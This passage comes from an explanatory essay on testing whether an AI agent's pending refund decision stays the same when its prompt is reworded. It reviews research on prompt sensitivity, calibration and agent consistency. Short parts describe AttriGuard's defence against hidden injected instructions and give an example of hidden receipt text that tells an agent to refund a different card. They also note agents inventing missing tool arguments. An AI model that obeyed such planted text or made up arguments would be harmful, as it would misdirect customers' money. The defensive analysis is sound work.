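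Raj and colleagues test for this with U-statistics, which are averages of a measure over all pairs in a sample. For each task, they add the agreement among runs of the original to the agreement among runs of the altered version, then subtract twice the agreement between the two groups. If agreement means an exact match, the result is 2(*W* − *B*). They average this result over all tasks, divide by its standard deviation and multiply by the square root of the number of tasks. A score above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

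Suppose that 200 past refunds have an average *W* − *B* of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The factor of two cancels, so the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.3 × √200, or about 2.4, and the shop can conclude that wording has some effect. Bad rewordings would produce a false effect. A low average can also hide a few refunds in which the wording decides the outcome, so the shop should also look at the largest individual values.

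Raj and colleagues also test whether an agent is perfectly consistent. This test is less useful because an agent fails it after a single disagreement.

When comparing agents, the shop should also allow for how often each one is right. An agent that handles half of its cases correctly can vary more in its results than one that is right 95% of the time. The largest possible variance in right-or-wrong results is 0.25 for the first agent and 0.0475 for the second. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance over repeated runs by this maximum, so that their consistency score reflects randomness more than ability.

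Published estimates of how much variation comes from wording are hard to transfer to another task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 100 answers from each of 12 models to each of ten prompts about uses for a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in the number of ideas. Variation between repeats of the same prompt accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively. Some of the prompts gave the model an example or a creative persona, so the 36% includes much more than the effect of rewording.

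*Brittlebench* (2026) treats its figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper limit, since the figure also absorbs any randomness in the answers.

A measured randomness of zero can also be an artifact of how the model was run. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions about values, using ten random seeds and 30 wordings. In 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question, seeds and wordings together produced more variation than the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no variation between seeds on any question, but its interface has no seed setting and the researchers ran it deterministically. They therefore treat the seed variation measured for the commercial models as a lower bound.

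### When repeats never vary

For many agent decisions, *W* is close to 1 even with normal random sampling. In the retail simulation by Xu and colleagues, the median entropy over the 17 possible next actions was about 0.005 nats, out of a maximum of 2.83. If one alternative held all the remaining probability, the leading action would have a probability of about 99.94%, and ten repeats would include a different action less than 1% of the time. The entropy figure covers only the tools' names, so the arguments may have varied more. The researchers also read the probabilities directly, without letting the model write out its reasoning first, which would have allowed more random variation.

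Tool calls seem to vary less than ordinary text because the tool definitions restrict what a model can write. Across eight small open models, Ye and colleagues found an average token probability of 0.97 in tool calls and 0.71 in answers to factual questions. Ten samples contained an average of 3.4 distinct calls, compared with 6.4 distinct answers. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly added the year 1882 to a request about a Rodin sculpture in every sample.

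A model can give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, yet change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked for a ranked list of the top 20 genes. Ten runs of the same prompt produced nearly identical lists. Riasat then compared the lists from two similar wordings by dividing the number of genes they shared by the number that appeared in either list.

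| Model | Overlap between the two wordings | Shared genes, if both lists have 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

Resampling alone would have made all three models look equally dependable. However, the two prompts were not perfect paraphrases, because one put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect. Gemini may therefore have been following slightly different instructions.

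When *W* is close to 1, chance can explain very few flips, so even one is worth investigating. It probably means that the new wording changed the decision or that the variant changed the meaning of the question. Repeats add almost no information in such cases, so the program can use every call for a new variant.

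## How well instability predicts a bad decision

The shop needs to know whether the refund is wrong. A flip shows only that something other than the facts of the case changed the agent's answer.

Instability should predict mistakes, but imperfectly. All the variants share one correct answer, so if the answers differ, some of them must be wrong. If the most common action makes up seven of ten answers, at most seven can be right, whichever action is correct. But if all ten answers match, they can all be right or all be wrong.

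*Inv-Entropy* (2025) gives a geometric version of this argument, in which the correct answers are heights on a map. Questions with the same meaning lie along one contour line, so a perfect model would give the same height at every point on it. The more the model's heights vary along the line, the more the slopes of its map differ from the true slopes. But this test can't detect a constant error, such as a map that is 100 metres too high everywhere.

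Only experiments can show how strongly instability predicts a bad decision. Most have used ordinary questions, and some have used agents' complete runs. The work closest to testing a pending decision used single tool calls.

### An early version of the score

In March 2024, researchers at the software company Intuit described a method much like a stability probe. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, altered a question several times, collected the model's answers and calculated a confidence score:

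> *c* = Σ *wᵢ* *s*(*y*₀, *yᵢ*) ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

*y*₀ is the answer to the original question, and *yᵢ* is the answer to variant *i*. The function *s* measures how similar the two answers are. For yes/no questions, it is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The weight *wᵢ* measures how similar the variant's wording is to the original. If all the weights are equal, the score for a yes/no question is 1 minus the flip rate. The weights reduce the effect of a bad paraphrase, but they give the most influence to near-copies of the original, which are the weakest test of stability.

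Altering a question can reveal more than repeating it. For example, GPT-3 wrongly answered "no" when asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, and gave that answer a likelihood of 92%. Resampling would mostly return "no" again and suggest high confidence. But two of four paraphrases produced "yes", with likelihoods of 83% and 94%, so the score was 0.50. One of those two paraphrases only moved "before Kendrick Lamar" to the start of the question.

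Gao and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. They altered prompts by paraphrasing them, adding meaningless characters, or changing the general instructions. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Their method reduced this error by about half on average compared with the alternatives, and by 30% to 70% depending on the model and the questions. The benefit levelled off at about five variants. Paraphrasing gave the best calibration in more than half of the tests.

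Besides rewording, part of the improvement came from raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The method's settings were tuned on 30 sample questions, and the tuning raised the temperature in all five published examples. A higher temperature tended to improve calibration by itself, because it made overconfident models vary their answers more.

Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better detection of mistakes. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right and has a confidence of 1.0 in every answer. Its calibration error is 0.3. Lowering every score to 0.7 removes the calibration error, but the scores still can't separate the seven right answers from the three wrong ones. Gao and colleagues found that their scores usually had the strongest correlation with accuracy, which suggests ranking improved too, but they did not report AUROC.

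Researchers also disagree about what the score measures. Gao and colleagues altered the questions to expose gaps in a model's knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the method under input uncertainty, which it attributes to ambiguous questions that even a perfect model couldn't settle. A refund decision could flip because the model misunderstands the policy or because the customer's message is unclear.

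### Neutral sentences against other signals

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of signals, covering 16 models and six sets of questions. For each question, they collected 30 answers to the original wording and 30 to a version with a neutral sentence added in front, then scored how much the two groups differed. They compared this score with agreement among repeated answers to the same question, agreement among answers to paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence. The table shows each signal's average AUROC for separating questions that a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

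| Questions | Neutral sentence | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Short biographies | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Writing code | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| High school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

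Neutral sentences beat resampling on every set, by an average of about 0.04. The type of question mattered much more than the choice between these two methods. Both worked well on arithmetic and were only slightly better than chance on statistics.

The advantage was also less consistent for stronger models. With GPT-4.1, neutral sentences did better than resampling on three of the six sets and worse on the other three. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so a shop's own agent may not show the average gain.

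A small open model can write the sentences. On the short factual questions, sentences from Qwen3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.833, slightly above the 0.823 for GPT-4.1's sentences. Random web text gave 0.801, so even text on an unrelated subject was somewhat useful. Qwen3-8B wrote 6,000 usable sentences in about 32 minutes on one graphics processor.

Wu and colleagues' formula should not be copied into a probe without changes. For answers that either match or don't, their score is:

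> 1 − (*W* − *B*)

*W* and *B* measure agreement within and between the two groups of answers. A model that chooses between two actions at random, with or without the neutral sentence, gets a perfect score because its *W* and *B* are both 0.5. The low scores reported for the short factual questions are also hard to reconcile with this formula, so the published description may be incomplete.

Wu and colleagues also tested *B* alone, which falls when answers vary for any reason. On the short factual questions, its AUROC was 0.813, nearly as high as the main score's. A probe that compares each variant's answer with the pending decision works in much the same way.

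### Whether paraphrasing really does worse

Paraphrasing did worse than resampling on all six sets, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. However, the detailed results contain patterns that separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce:

- On the arithmetic problems, paraphrasing's AUROC is exactly 0.020 below resampling's for every one of the 16 models.
- On the coding and short factual questions, the gap varies between models, but each model's gap is almost identical on all four measures in the tables.
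- For nearly every model, the gap in AUROC on the biographies matches the gap on the statistics questions to within about 0.001.

These patterns suggest an error in the tables, so the paraphrasing figures for those five sets aren't safe to rely on until the researchers explain the patterns. The neutral-sentence figures don't show the same patterns. On the remaining set, which covers common sense, paraphrasing (0.634) and resampling (0.643) almost tied, and paraphrasing did better for five of the 16 models.

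The two studies also scored paraphrases differently. Gao and colleagues compared the answers to paraphrases with the original answer, whereas Wu and colleagues compared them only with one another. If every paraphrase changed the answer to the same new one, Gao and colleagues' score would be 0 and Wu and colleagues' paraphrasing score would be 1, the maximum. For neutral sentences, however, Wu and colleagues compared the new answers with the original ones. The two methods in their table therefore differ in both the kind of variant and the kind of score, so the table can't show which caused the difference in results.

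Temperature may also explain part of the contrast. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 throughout, while Gao and colleagues started from 0.7 in their published example and often raised it for their own method. The samples in Gao and colleagues' resampling baseline therefore varied less.

The number of samples is a less likely explanation. Gao and colleagues saw little benefit beyond five variants, and Wu and colleagues found that their results settled after about 20 answers.

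The quality of the paraphrases could matter more. Wu and colleagues blame the poor results partly on paraphrases that changed the meaning of the question. They asked a model to preserve the logical content, but they don't describe checking that it did. Paraphrases that change the meaning cause flips unrelated to mistakes, so the variants that cause the most flips aren't necessarily the best at finding errors.

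Paraphrases can still expose real weaknesses. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that their answers frequently depended on the wording. The models often answered correctly for at least one paraphrase, so they seem to contain the knowledge but not use it reliably. A probe should therefore include neutral sentences and carefully checked paraphrases, and compare every answer with the pending decision.

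### Agents that repeat a whole task

The studies of agents mostly repeat the same task without rewording it, so the runs differ only because of the model's randomness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required information from several documents. In these 8,000 runs, the agents could search for documents, open them and submit an answer.

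Agents that took similar steps across repeated runs were more often right. Accuracy ranged from 82% to 87% across models when a model's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and from 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. The AUROC for detecting a wrong majority answer ranged from 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are slightly optimistic because Mehta chose which consistency measure to report for each model after seeing which performed best.

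Some of this connection exists because hard questions cause both disagreement and mistakes. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the four models' average accuracy. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the connection remained for three models but disappeared for Claude, which was right so often that there were few mistakes to predict. A shop can still benefit from a signal that mostly detects hard cases, but it should check whether something easier to measure, such as the length of the customer's message or the price, would find the same ones.

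Mehta also tested a filter that accepts an answer only if three runs agree. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows roughly how often a single run was right on the questions where the three runs disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Questions where three runs agree | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | about 58% |
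| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% | about 71% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% | about 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% | about 70% |

The filter raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the models by rejecting between 38% and 46% of the questions, but most of the answers it rejected would have been right. It hardly improved Gemini's accuracy, even though Gemini had the highest AUROC. That AUROC came from counting different sequences of actions, whereas the filter compared only the final answers.

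Agreement on a single early step was much less informative. Whether an agent took the same second action in each run predicted the final result with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. This is another reason to probe the refund rather than the lookups before it. An agent can search in several sensible ways and still reach the right answer, but refunding the wrong order is a mistake however the agent searched.

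Ma and colleagues ran each task ten times, found the points where different runs had reached the same state, and measured how often the agents took the same action there. This is better than comparing runs by step number. Two agents may be in different situations at their fifth step, so a difference in their fifth actions is weak evidence that they would decide differently in the same situation.

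In one household task, an agent had to put a salt shaker on a cabinet. Five of ten runs began by looking around and the other five went straight to a countertop, so only 44% of pairs of runs agreed on the first action. All ten later reached the same countertop, acted identically from then on and succeeded. Matching the states showed that the runs differed only during the search.

Across three models and three sets of tasks, this score had an average AUROC of 0.811 for predicting whether the agent would succeed in at least half of its runs. The best of the earlier consistency scores averaged 0.729, and Mehta's count of different action sequences averaged 0.632. Ignoring the actions' arguments lowered the new score's average to 0.794. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4 mini on household tasks, from 0.907 to 0.807.

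The results varied widely between types of task:

| Tasks | Agreement at shared states | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.907 to 0.962 | 0.829 to 0.890 |
| Phone-style apps | 0.754 to 0.883 | 0.727 to 0.873 |
| Online shopping | 0.636 to 0.718 | 0.633 to 0.667 |

Shopping agents nearly always searched, opened a product, chose its options and bought it. Ma and colleagues suggest that failed runs therefore looked much like successful ones. Refunds also follow a short routine, so their results should be closer to those of the shopping tasks than to those of the household ones.

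These results support using a frozen state, which guarantees that every variant starts from the same situation. They don't show how much rewording would add. Ma and colleagues also predicted whether a whole task would succeed, while a probe has to judge one action.

### Why stated confidence did better in one study

Stated confidence was close to useless in two of the studies. Its average AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.54 across Wu and colleagues' six sets of questions. Mehta asked three models to rate their answers after each run, and the AUROC of those ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. Agreement between runs scored 0.65 to 0.74 on the same questions, and adding the ratings didn't help.

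In Ma and colleagues' study, stated confidence averaged 0.769, better than every earlier consistency score they tested. Their newer models may have helped. The agents were also judging whether a whole run had succeeded, so they could use its results, such as an error message or a page confirming a purchase. An agent that has only proposed a refund has no result to look at, so the 0.769 may overstate how useful stated confidence would be before an action.

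### Single tool calls

Ye and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could identify wrong tool calls before anything ran, which comes closest to the timing of a stability probe. They gave eight small open models requests and descriptions of the available functions, then sampled ten calls for each request and measured how much the calls varied. They also recorded the probability each model assigned to the tokens in its most likely call, and asked the model whether its call was correct.

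With the request types combined, the AUROC was 0.72 for variation among the ten samples, 0.76 for token likelihood and 0.68 for asking the model. A baseline that used only the length of the call scored 0.61. Repeated sampling had no advantage over token likelihood here, despite taking ten times as many calls.

A shop whose provider reveals token likelihoods can therefore use them as a quick first check. They can't replace a probe, because a likelihood describes the model's response to only one wording. In the Jay-Z example, the wrong answer had a likelihood of 92% until the wording changed.

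### The experiment that seems to be missing

Searches found no study that rewords an agent's pending action and measures whether changes in its decision predict a wrong or harmful action. One may exist, but the evidence for stability probes currently comes from related studies. Those that change the wording mostly use questions with known answers, and those that test agents mostly vary only the randomness between runs.

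*AttriGuard* (2026) describes the most similar system the searches found. It defends agents against harmful instructions hidden in material they read, such as emails or web pages, by comparing the agent's proposed tool call with the actions of a second "shadow" agent. A judging model allows the call if it resembles any of the shadow agent's actions or is clearly a sensible step towards the user's goal. The model blocks calls that do something harmful the user didn't ask for or that have the wrong target, such as another recipient.

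This setup checks an action before it runs, but it is designed to detect hijacking rather than mistakes. The judge's instructions include the rule "If the Shadow Agent did it, it is BENIGN by definition," so if both agents misread the refund policy in the same way, the judge would allow the payment.

Until somebody runs the missing experiment, a shop can only estimate how well a probe will work. AUROCs were about 0.64 to 0.72 in Ma and colleagues' shopping tasks and 0.72 in Ye and colleagues' repeated tool calls. Changing the wording might improve on these figures, since neutral sentences usually work better than resampling on ordinary questions. A shop can reasonably start by assuming an AUROC of around 0.7 for refunds, but it has to measure the real figure on its own past cases.

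### What an AUROC of 0.7 means in practice

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refund decisions and gets 95% of them right. The probe flags 60% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. If the probe can only flag or pass a decision, its AUROC is the average of the share of wrong decisions it flags and the share of right decisions it passes. In this example, the AUROC is (0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 2, or 0.7.

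| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

About 14% of the flagged decisions are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions and 2.6% of those that passed. A person who reviews the 220 flagged cases will see 30 of the 50 mistakes, nearly three times as many as the 11 or so they would see in 220 random cases. Most flagged refunds are still correct, though, and the probe misses the other 20 mistakes.

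A signal of this strength is good enough for deciding which refunds a person should look at first. It is too weak to justify refusing a customer's refund because the answers differed, or approving a $1,840 payment because they matched. Ma and colleagues likewise advise against using consistency alone to authorise actions with serious consequences.

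## Unstable decisions that are not bad

In the refund example, the probe flagged 220 of 1,000 decisions, and 190 of those were right. False alarms like these can come from chance, a choice between two equally good actions, a missing fact, an unclear request or a fault in the probe. A simple model of close decisions explains why a sound decision can flip.

### How close decisions flip

Suppose the agent's model gives each possible action a score and picks the highest. The margin, *m*, is the score of its favourite minus the score of the runner-up. Each way of presenting the question changes this difference by a random amount, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of *s*. If these changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a variant reverses the choice with probability:

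> Φ(−|*m*| ÷ *s*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If the result is a flip probability of *p* for each variant, the chance of at least one flip in six independent variants is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶.

| Margin | One variant flips | At least one of six flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.5*s* | 31% | 89% |
| *s* | 16% | 65% |
| 2*s* | 2.3% | 13% |

A probe that flags a decision when any of six variants flips it will therefore stop about one in eight decisions with a margin of 2*s*, even though that margin is fairly firm.

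The formula assumes that the pending decision is the model's usual choice, but the agent made that decision under one particular presentation, which may have favoured the runner-up. With a margin of 0.5*s*, the agent proposes the runner-up 31% of the time, and in those cases each variant has a 69% chance of flipping the decision. If more than half of the variants flip it, the original wording was probably the unusual one.

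The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this kind of model in 1927 to describe how people compare things, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a version of it to language models' choices. Thurstone's approach is too simple for some of those choices. If a language model had a single ranking plus independent noise, and usually preferred A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as strongly as either. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open models that compared cities, isotopes, jokes, and people in the path of a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Such inconsistencies remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

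Chawla and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they had several rankings of the options and used a different one each time. An agent that answers "refund" 60% of the time and "pass the case to a person" 40% of the time might be nearly indifferent, or it might be switching between two firm, opposite rankings. You can't tell which from the flip rate. But several rankings can't be the whole explanation, because the best fit for Gemma 4 31B used only one ranking on three of the four tasks, even though that model's choices had also failed the test.

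### Closeness is not cost

The margin measures how close two actions look to the model, which has no necessary connection to what the shop loses if the agent picks the wrong one. Here are three invented choices:

| Choice | Margin | One variant flips | Loss from a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the old refund tool or the new one, which do the same thing | 0 | 50% | None |
| Confirm the refund by email or by text message | 0.5*s* | 31% | Almost none |
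| Refund order 7731 or the customer's other order, 7713 | 2*s* | 2.3% | Up to $1,840 |

The probe would nearly always flag the first choice and seldom flag the third, although only the third can cost the shop much money.

*Utility Engineering* includes an example of a close choice. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When the sum rose to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum fell to $1,000, it chose the car in both. The researchers interpret "always A" as a learned way of expressing indifference, because treating such answers as a 50–50 split helped them predict the models' other choices. But a position bias that decides near-ties would produce the same pattern, so the data don't establish that the model was expressing indifference. Under either explanation, order mattered only when the model valued the two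 options about equally. Their actual values may have been far apart, since a new car costs many times $3,000.

Sometimes a decision is unstable because the options are nearly the same. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe a question that asks what most shop goods are, even during a sale, where the leading answers were "overpriced" and "expensive". InstructGPT was also sensitive to option order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, which suggests that the closeness often comes from the question rather than the particular model.

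Equally good options don't always cause flips. Blankenstein and colleagues found that some models strongly favoured one of several tools that did the same job, wherever it appeared in the list. A stable choice among such tools isn't evidence that the chosen one is better.

### Two tools with more or less at stake

*Advertising to Agents* tested how order effects change when the choice matters. In each trial, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini received a request and two tool listings, and had to call one of the tools. Every trial ran with the listings in both orders. The order gap is how many percentage points more often a model chose a tool when it was listed first than when it was listed second.

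| Difference between the tools | Order gap, nano | Order gap, mini |
|---|---|---|
| None, identical listings | +72 | +72 |
| Different listings, equivalent tools | +47 | +78 |
| One tool lacks the region or language the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One tool has too small a numeric limit, but its listing praises it | −71 | −14 |

When the tools were identical or equivalent, their order strongly affected the choice, but this did no harm because either tool would do. Order had no effect when the choice mattered, as when the user wanted a weather forecast for Nairobi and one tool covered only the United States. In these cases, a high flip rate would have meant only that the tools were about equally suitable.

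The last row is different because many of its unstable decisions were mistakes. In one of these tasks, the agent had to email a newsletter to 120 subscribers. One tool had a listing full of praise but could reach only three recipients at a time. The other was described plainly and could reach 500. Across four tasks like this, judging by the figures, nano chose the capable tool about 85% of the time when it was listed second, but only 14% of the time when it was listed first. Swapping their order would have exposed many of these mistakes.

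The margin model explains part of this result. Praise raised the score of one tool and the larger limit raised the score of the other, so the margin was small even though one tool couldn't do the job. The margin model doesn't explain why nano switched to favouring the second tool. When the listings gave the limits in a separate field and left out the praise, nano's accuracy rose from 49% to 88% and the order gap shrank to −20, so its choices became both more accurate and more stable.

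These comparisons cover two small models, and the researcher saw the data before choosing to compare order gaps by condition. The direction of the effect also varies between models. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two neutral listings by 59 points.

### Checking the probe first

A fault in the probe is the easiest cause to rule out, and the other follow-ups are pointless if the flip isn't real. To check for one, somebody reads the variant and the agent's full reply. The variant may have changed the question despite the checks on rewordings, or the parser (the code that turns a reply into an action) may have extracted the wrong action. If the agent writes "No need to pass this to a person, just refund it", a parser that searches for "pass this to a person" will record an escalation instead of a refund.

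A language model can replace a rigid parser, but better code may be enough. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used code that simplified expressions and recognised equivalent ones. The resulting model rankings were almost as consistent across templates as those from a language-model judge, with average rank correlations of 0.959 for the code and 0.965 for the judge.

Past cases can also reveal a bad variant. If one template flips the decision on 30 of 100 old refunds and the other nine flip two or three each, the problem is probably that template.

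### Finding a tie

To recognise a tie, the shop has to compare the consequences of the competing actions. If the actions would leave different records, somebody has to judge whether the difference matters.

Comparing answers alone can't show whether an unstable decision is bad. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) demonstrates this with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set has one version with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. For example, a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War has two right answers. If a question has *N* equally good answers, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of 1/*N*. Its measured uncertainty is then log *N*, although every answer is right. One score based on agreement between repeated answers was less useful for rejecting wrong answers when questions had several right ones. Its performance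 fell from 0.51 with a single right answer to 0.39 with several, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 is perfect.

Some consequences appear only later in the task, so the program has to simulate them. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this from 1,036 saved decision points in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for testing agents. At each point, they made the agent try every kind of action allowed there: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or an irreversible one. After each one, the agent finished the task, and they scored the outcome for success, cost and serious errors.

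The scores were noisy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the process three times at temperature zero, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Some of those may have been near-ties, but one simulated run per action is too few to show which action is better. The shop should run each action several times and treat the actions as tied if their scores differ by no more than the variation between runs.

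### Fetching a missing fact

If the agent's answers differ because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should make them agree. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, used the disagreement to find out what was missing. In one example, they asked a model ten times about the energy changes in a flashlight. Five answers started with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. A second model, given these answers, attributed the disagreement to missing knowledge about what kind of energy a battery stores.

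For harder questions, the researchers searched the web for the missing idea and added a short passage about it. On physics questions where the original answers disagreed, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, but Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. Some of the gain may come from having any reference material, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Supplying the missing idea may also not be enough to correct the answer. Of the 40 uncertain physics and chemistry questions the researchers examined by hand, the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the passage, usually because of faulty logic or slips in long calculations.

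In the refund case, the agent may lack information about whether the shop counts a leak from a worn seal as a fault. The program can look this up in the product guide, add the answer to the frozen state and run the variants again. If the variants now lead to the same decision, the missing fact probably caused the instability.

### Asking about an unclear request

Suppose the customer had written only "It leaks. Please make this right." She might want a refund, a replacement or a repair, and the shop can't tell which from its records.

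The program can test whether ambiguity caused the split before it contacts her. It writes out each plausible reading and reruns the variants with that reading stated. If the agent always chooses a refund under "she wants her money back" and a replacement under "she wants a working machine", the ambiguity caused the split. If the answers still vary under a single reading, there is another cause.

A second model can also check the answers for signs of ambiguity. Nan and colleagues asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him, so the answers reflected different interpretations of "in 1920". This diagnosis is only roughly reliable. Clarifying the question reduced Llama 3 8B's uncertainty by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous, but also by 24% for those labelled as gaps in knowledge.

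A larger problem is that an ambiguous request may not cause any flips. The models in *Why Don't You Know?* almost never asked for clarification of the vague questions. They settled on one reading and often repeated it, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask the user to clarify it. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The background section of *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites similar results for agents, which tended to invent missing arguments for a tool call instead of asking for them. The shop should therefore have a model check each important request for ambiguity, even if the probe finds no flips.

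An agent doesn't need to ask about every ambiguity. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks only if the answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools. If the shop needs the machine back before it can offer either a refund or a replacement, the agent can send the return label first and ask later.

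The program also has to choose whether to ask the customer or search the records. Liu and colleagues trained a controller to choose between kinds of action, then tested it on 24 pairs of cases. In one case of each pair, the missing fact was in the environment, and in the other only the user knew it. The controller preferred looking it up in both cases, so it got none of the 24 pairs right. A shop can avoid this mistake with a fixed list of which facts are in its records, such as delivery dates, and which only the customer knows, such as what she wants.

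### Four versions of the espresso machine case

The table applies these follow-ups to four invented sets of answers about order 7731.

| Ten answers | Follow-up | Finding | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 "refund", 4 "pass the case to a person" | Compare the consequences | She gets the full amount either way, a few hours later if a person handles it | A near-tie |
| 7 "refund", 3 "decline the refund" | Look up whether a worn seal is a fault | It is, and all ten answers become "refund" | A missing fact |
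| 5 "refund", 5 "send a replacement" | Ask what she wants | She wants her money back | An ambiguous request |
| 9 "refund", 1 "ask for a receipt" | Read the variant that flipped | It says she "has a receipt", not that she attached it | A faulty variant |

The first and last cases are false alarms. In the second and third, the pending decision to refund was correct, but the agent didn't yet have good grounds for it, so the probe was still useful.

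### When instability is a reliable warning

Instability is good evidence of a bad decision under four conditions:

1. The variants are valid and the parser reads the replies correctly.
2. One action is clearly better than the others.
3. The frozen state contains the facts needed to identify that action.
4. The answers vary more across variants than across repeats of the unchanged question.

If all four conditions hold, something irrelevant has outweighed facts that should have settled the choice. The case of the praised email tool meets all four. The order of the two listings had no meaning, only one tool could do the job, both limits were in the text, and the models ran at temperature zero, which leaves little room for chance. The trials with identical listings fail the second condition.

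Whether the competing actions are about equally good is the hardest condition to check before a refund, because a program that already knew which was better wouldn't need a probe. The program can still check whether the actions differ in how much money moves, who receives it and whether the shop can reverse them. Refunding the wrong order is very different from refunding the right one, so even one flip between the two deserves attention.

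The model's training also affects how well uncertainty predicts mistakes. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to decide when to call a tool, answer directly, ask the user or decline. When they rewarded only correct decisions, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.5%, but the share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. When the reward also favoured lower uncertainty for right decisions than for wrong ones, accuracy reached 80.8% and uncertainty better distinguished right decisions from wrong ones. They measured uncertainty from token probabilities, not flips, but training for correctness alone could plausibly also make wrong decisions more stable under rewording. A shop that switches to a newly trained model therefore can't assume that flips still predict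 mistakes as well as before.

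## Stable decisions that are wrong

In the example of 1,000 refunds, the probe passed 20 of the 50 wrong decisions. More variants might catch a few of those, but some mistakes go undetected no matter how many variants the probe uses, because rewording a question doesn't remove their cause.

### What every variant inherits

Here are four ways the espresso machine case could go wrong without a single flip:

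| Cause | Example | Why rewording doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A firmly held false belief | The agent believes that new espresso machines normally leak, so it declines the refund | The same model answers every variant |
| A false fact in the context | The order record gives the wrong delivery date | Every variant repeats the date |
| A misread policy | The agent counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date | Every variant contains the same policy, and the agent makes the same slip |
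| A planted instruction | Hidden text in the receipt tells the agent to refund a different card | Every re-run starts from a frozen state that includes the receipt |

Models learn some false beliefs from people and repeat them consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a score of disagreement among five answers detected the model's mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports a similar problem when models predicted the effects of policies, such as fines at a daycare. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy from 79.6% to 80.5% overall, and from 69% to 71.9% on one group of cases with counterintuitive results.

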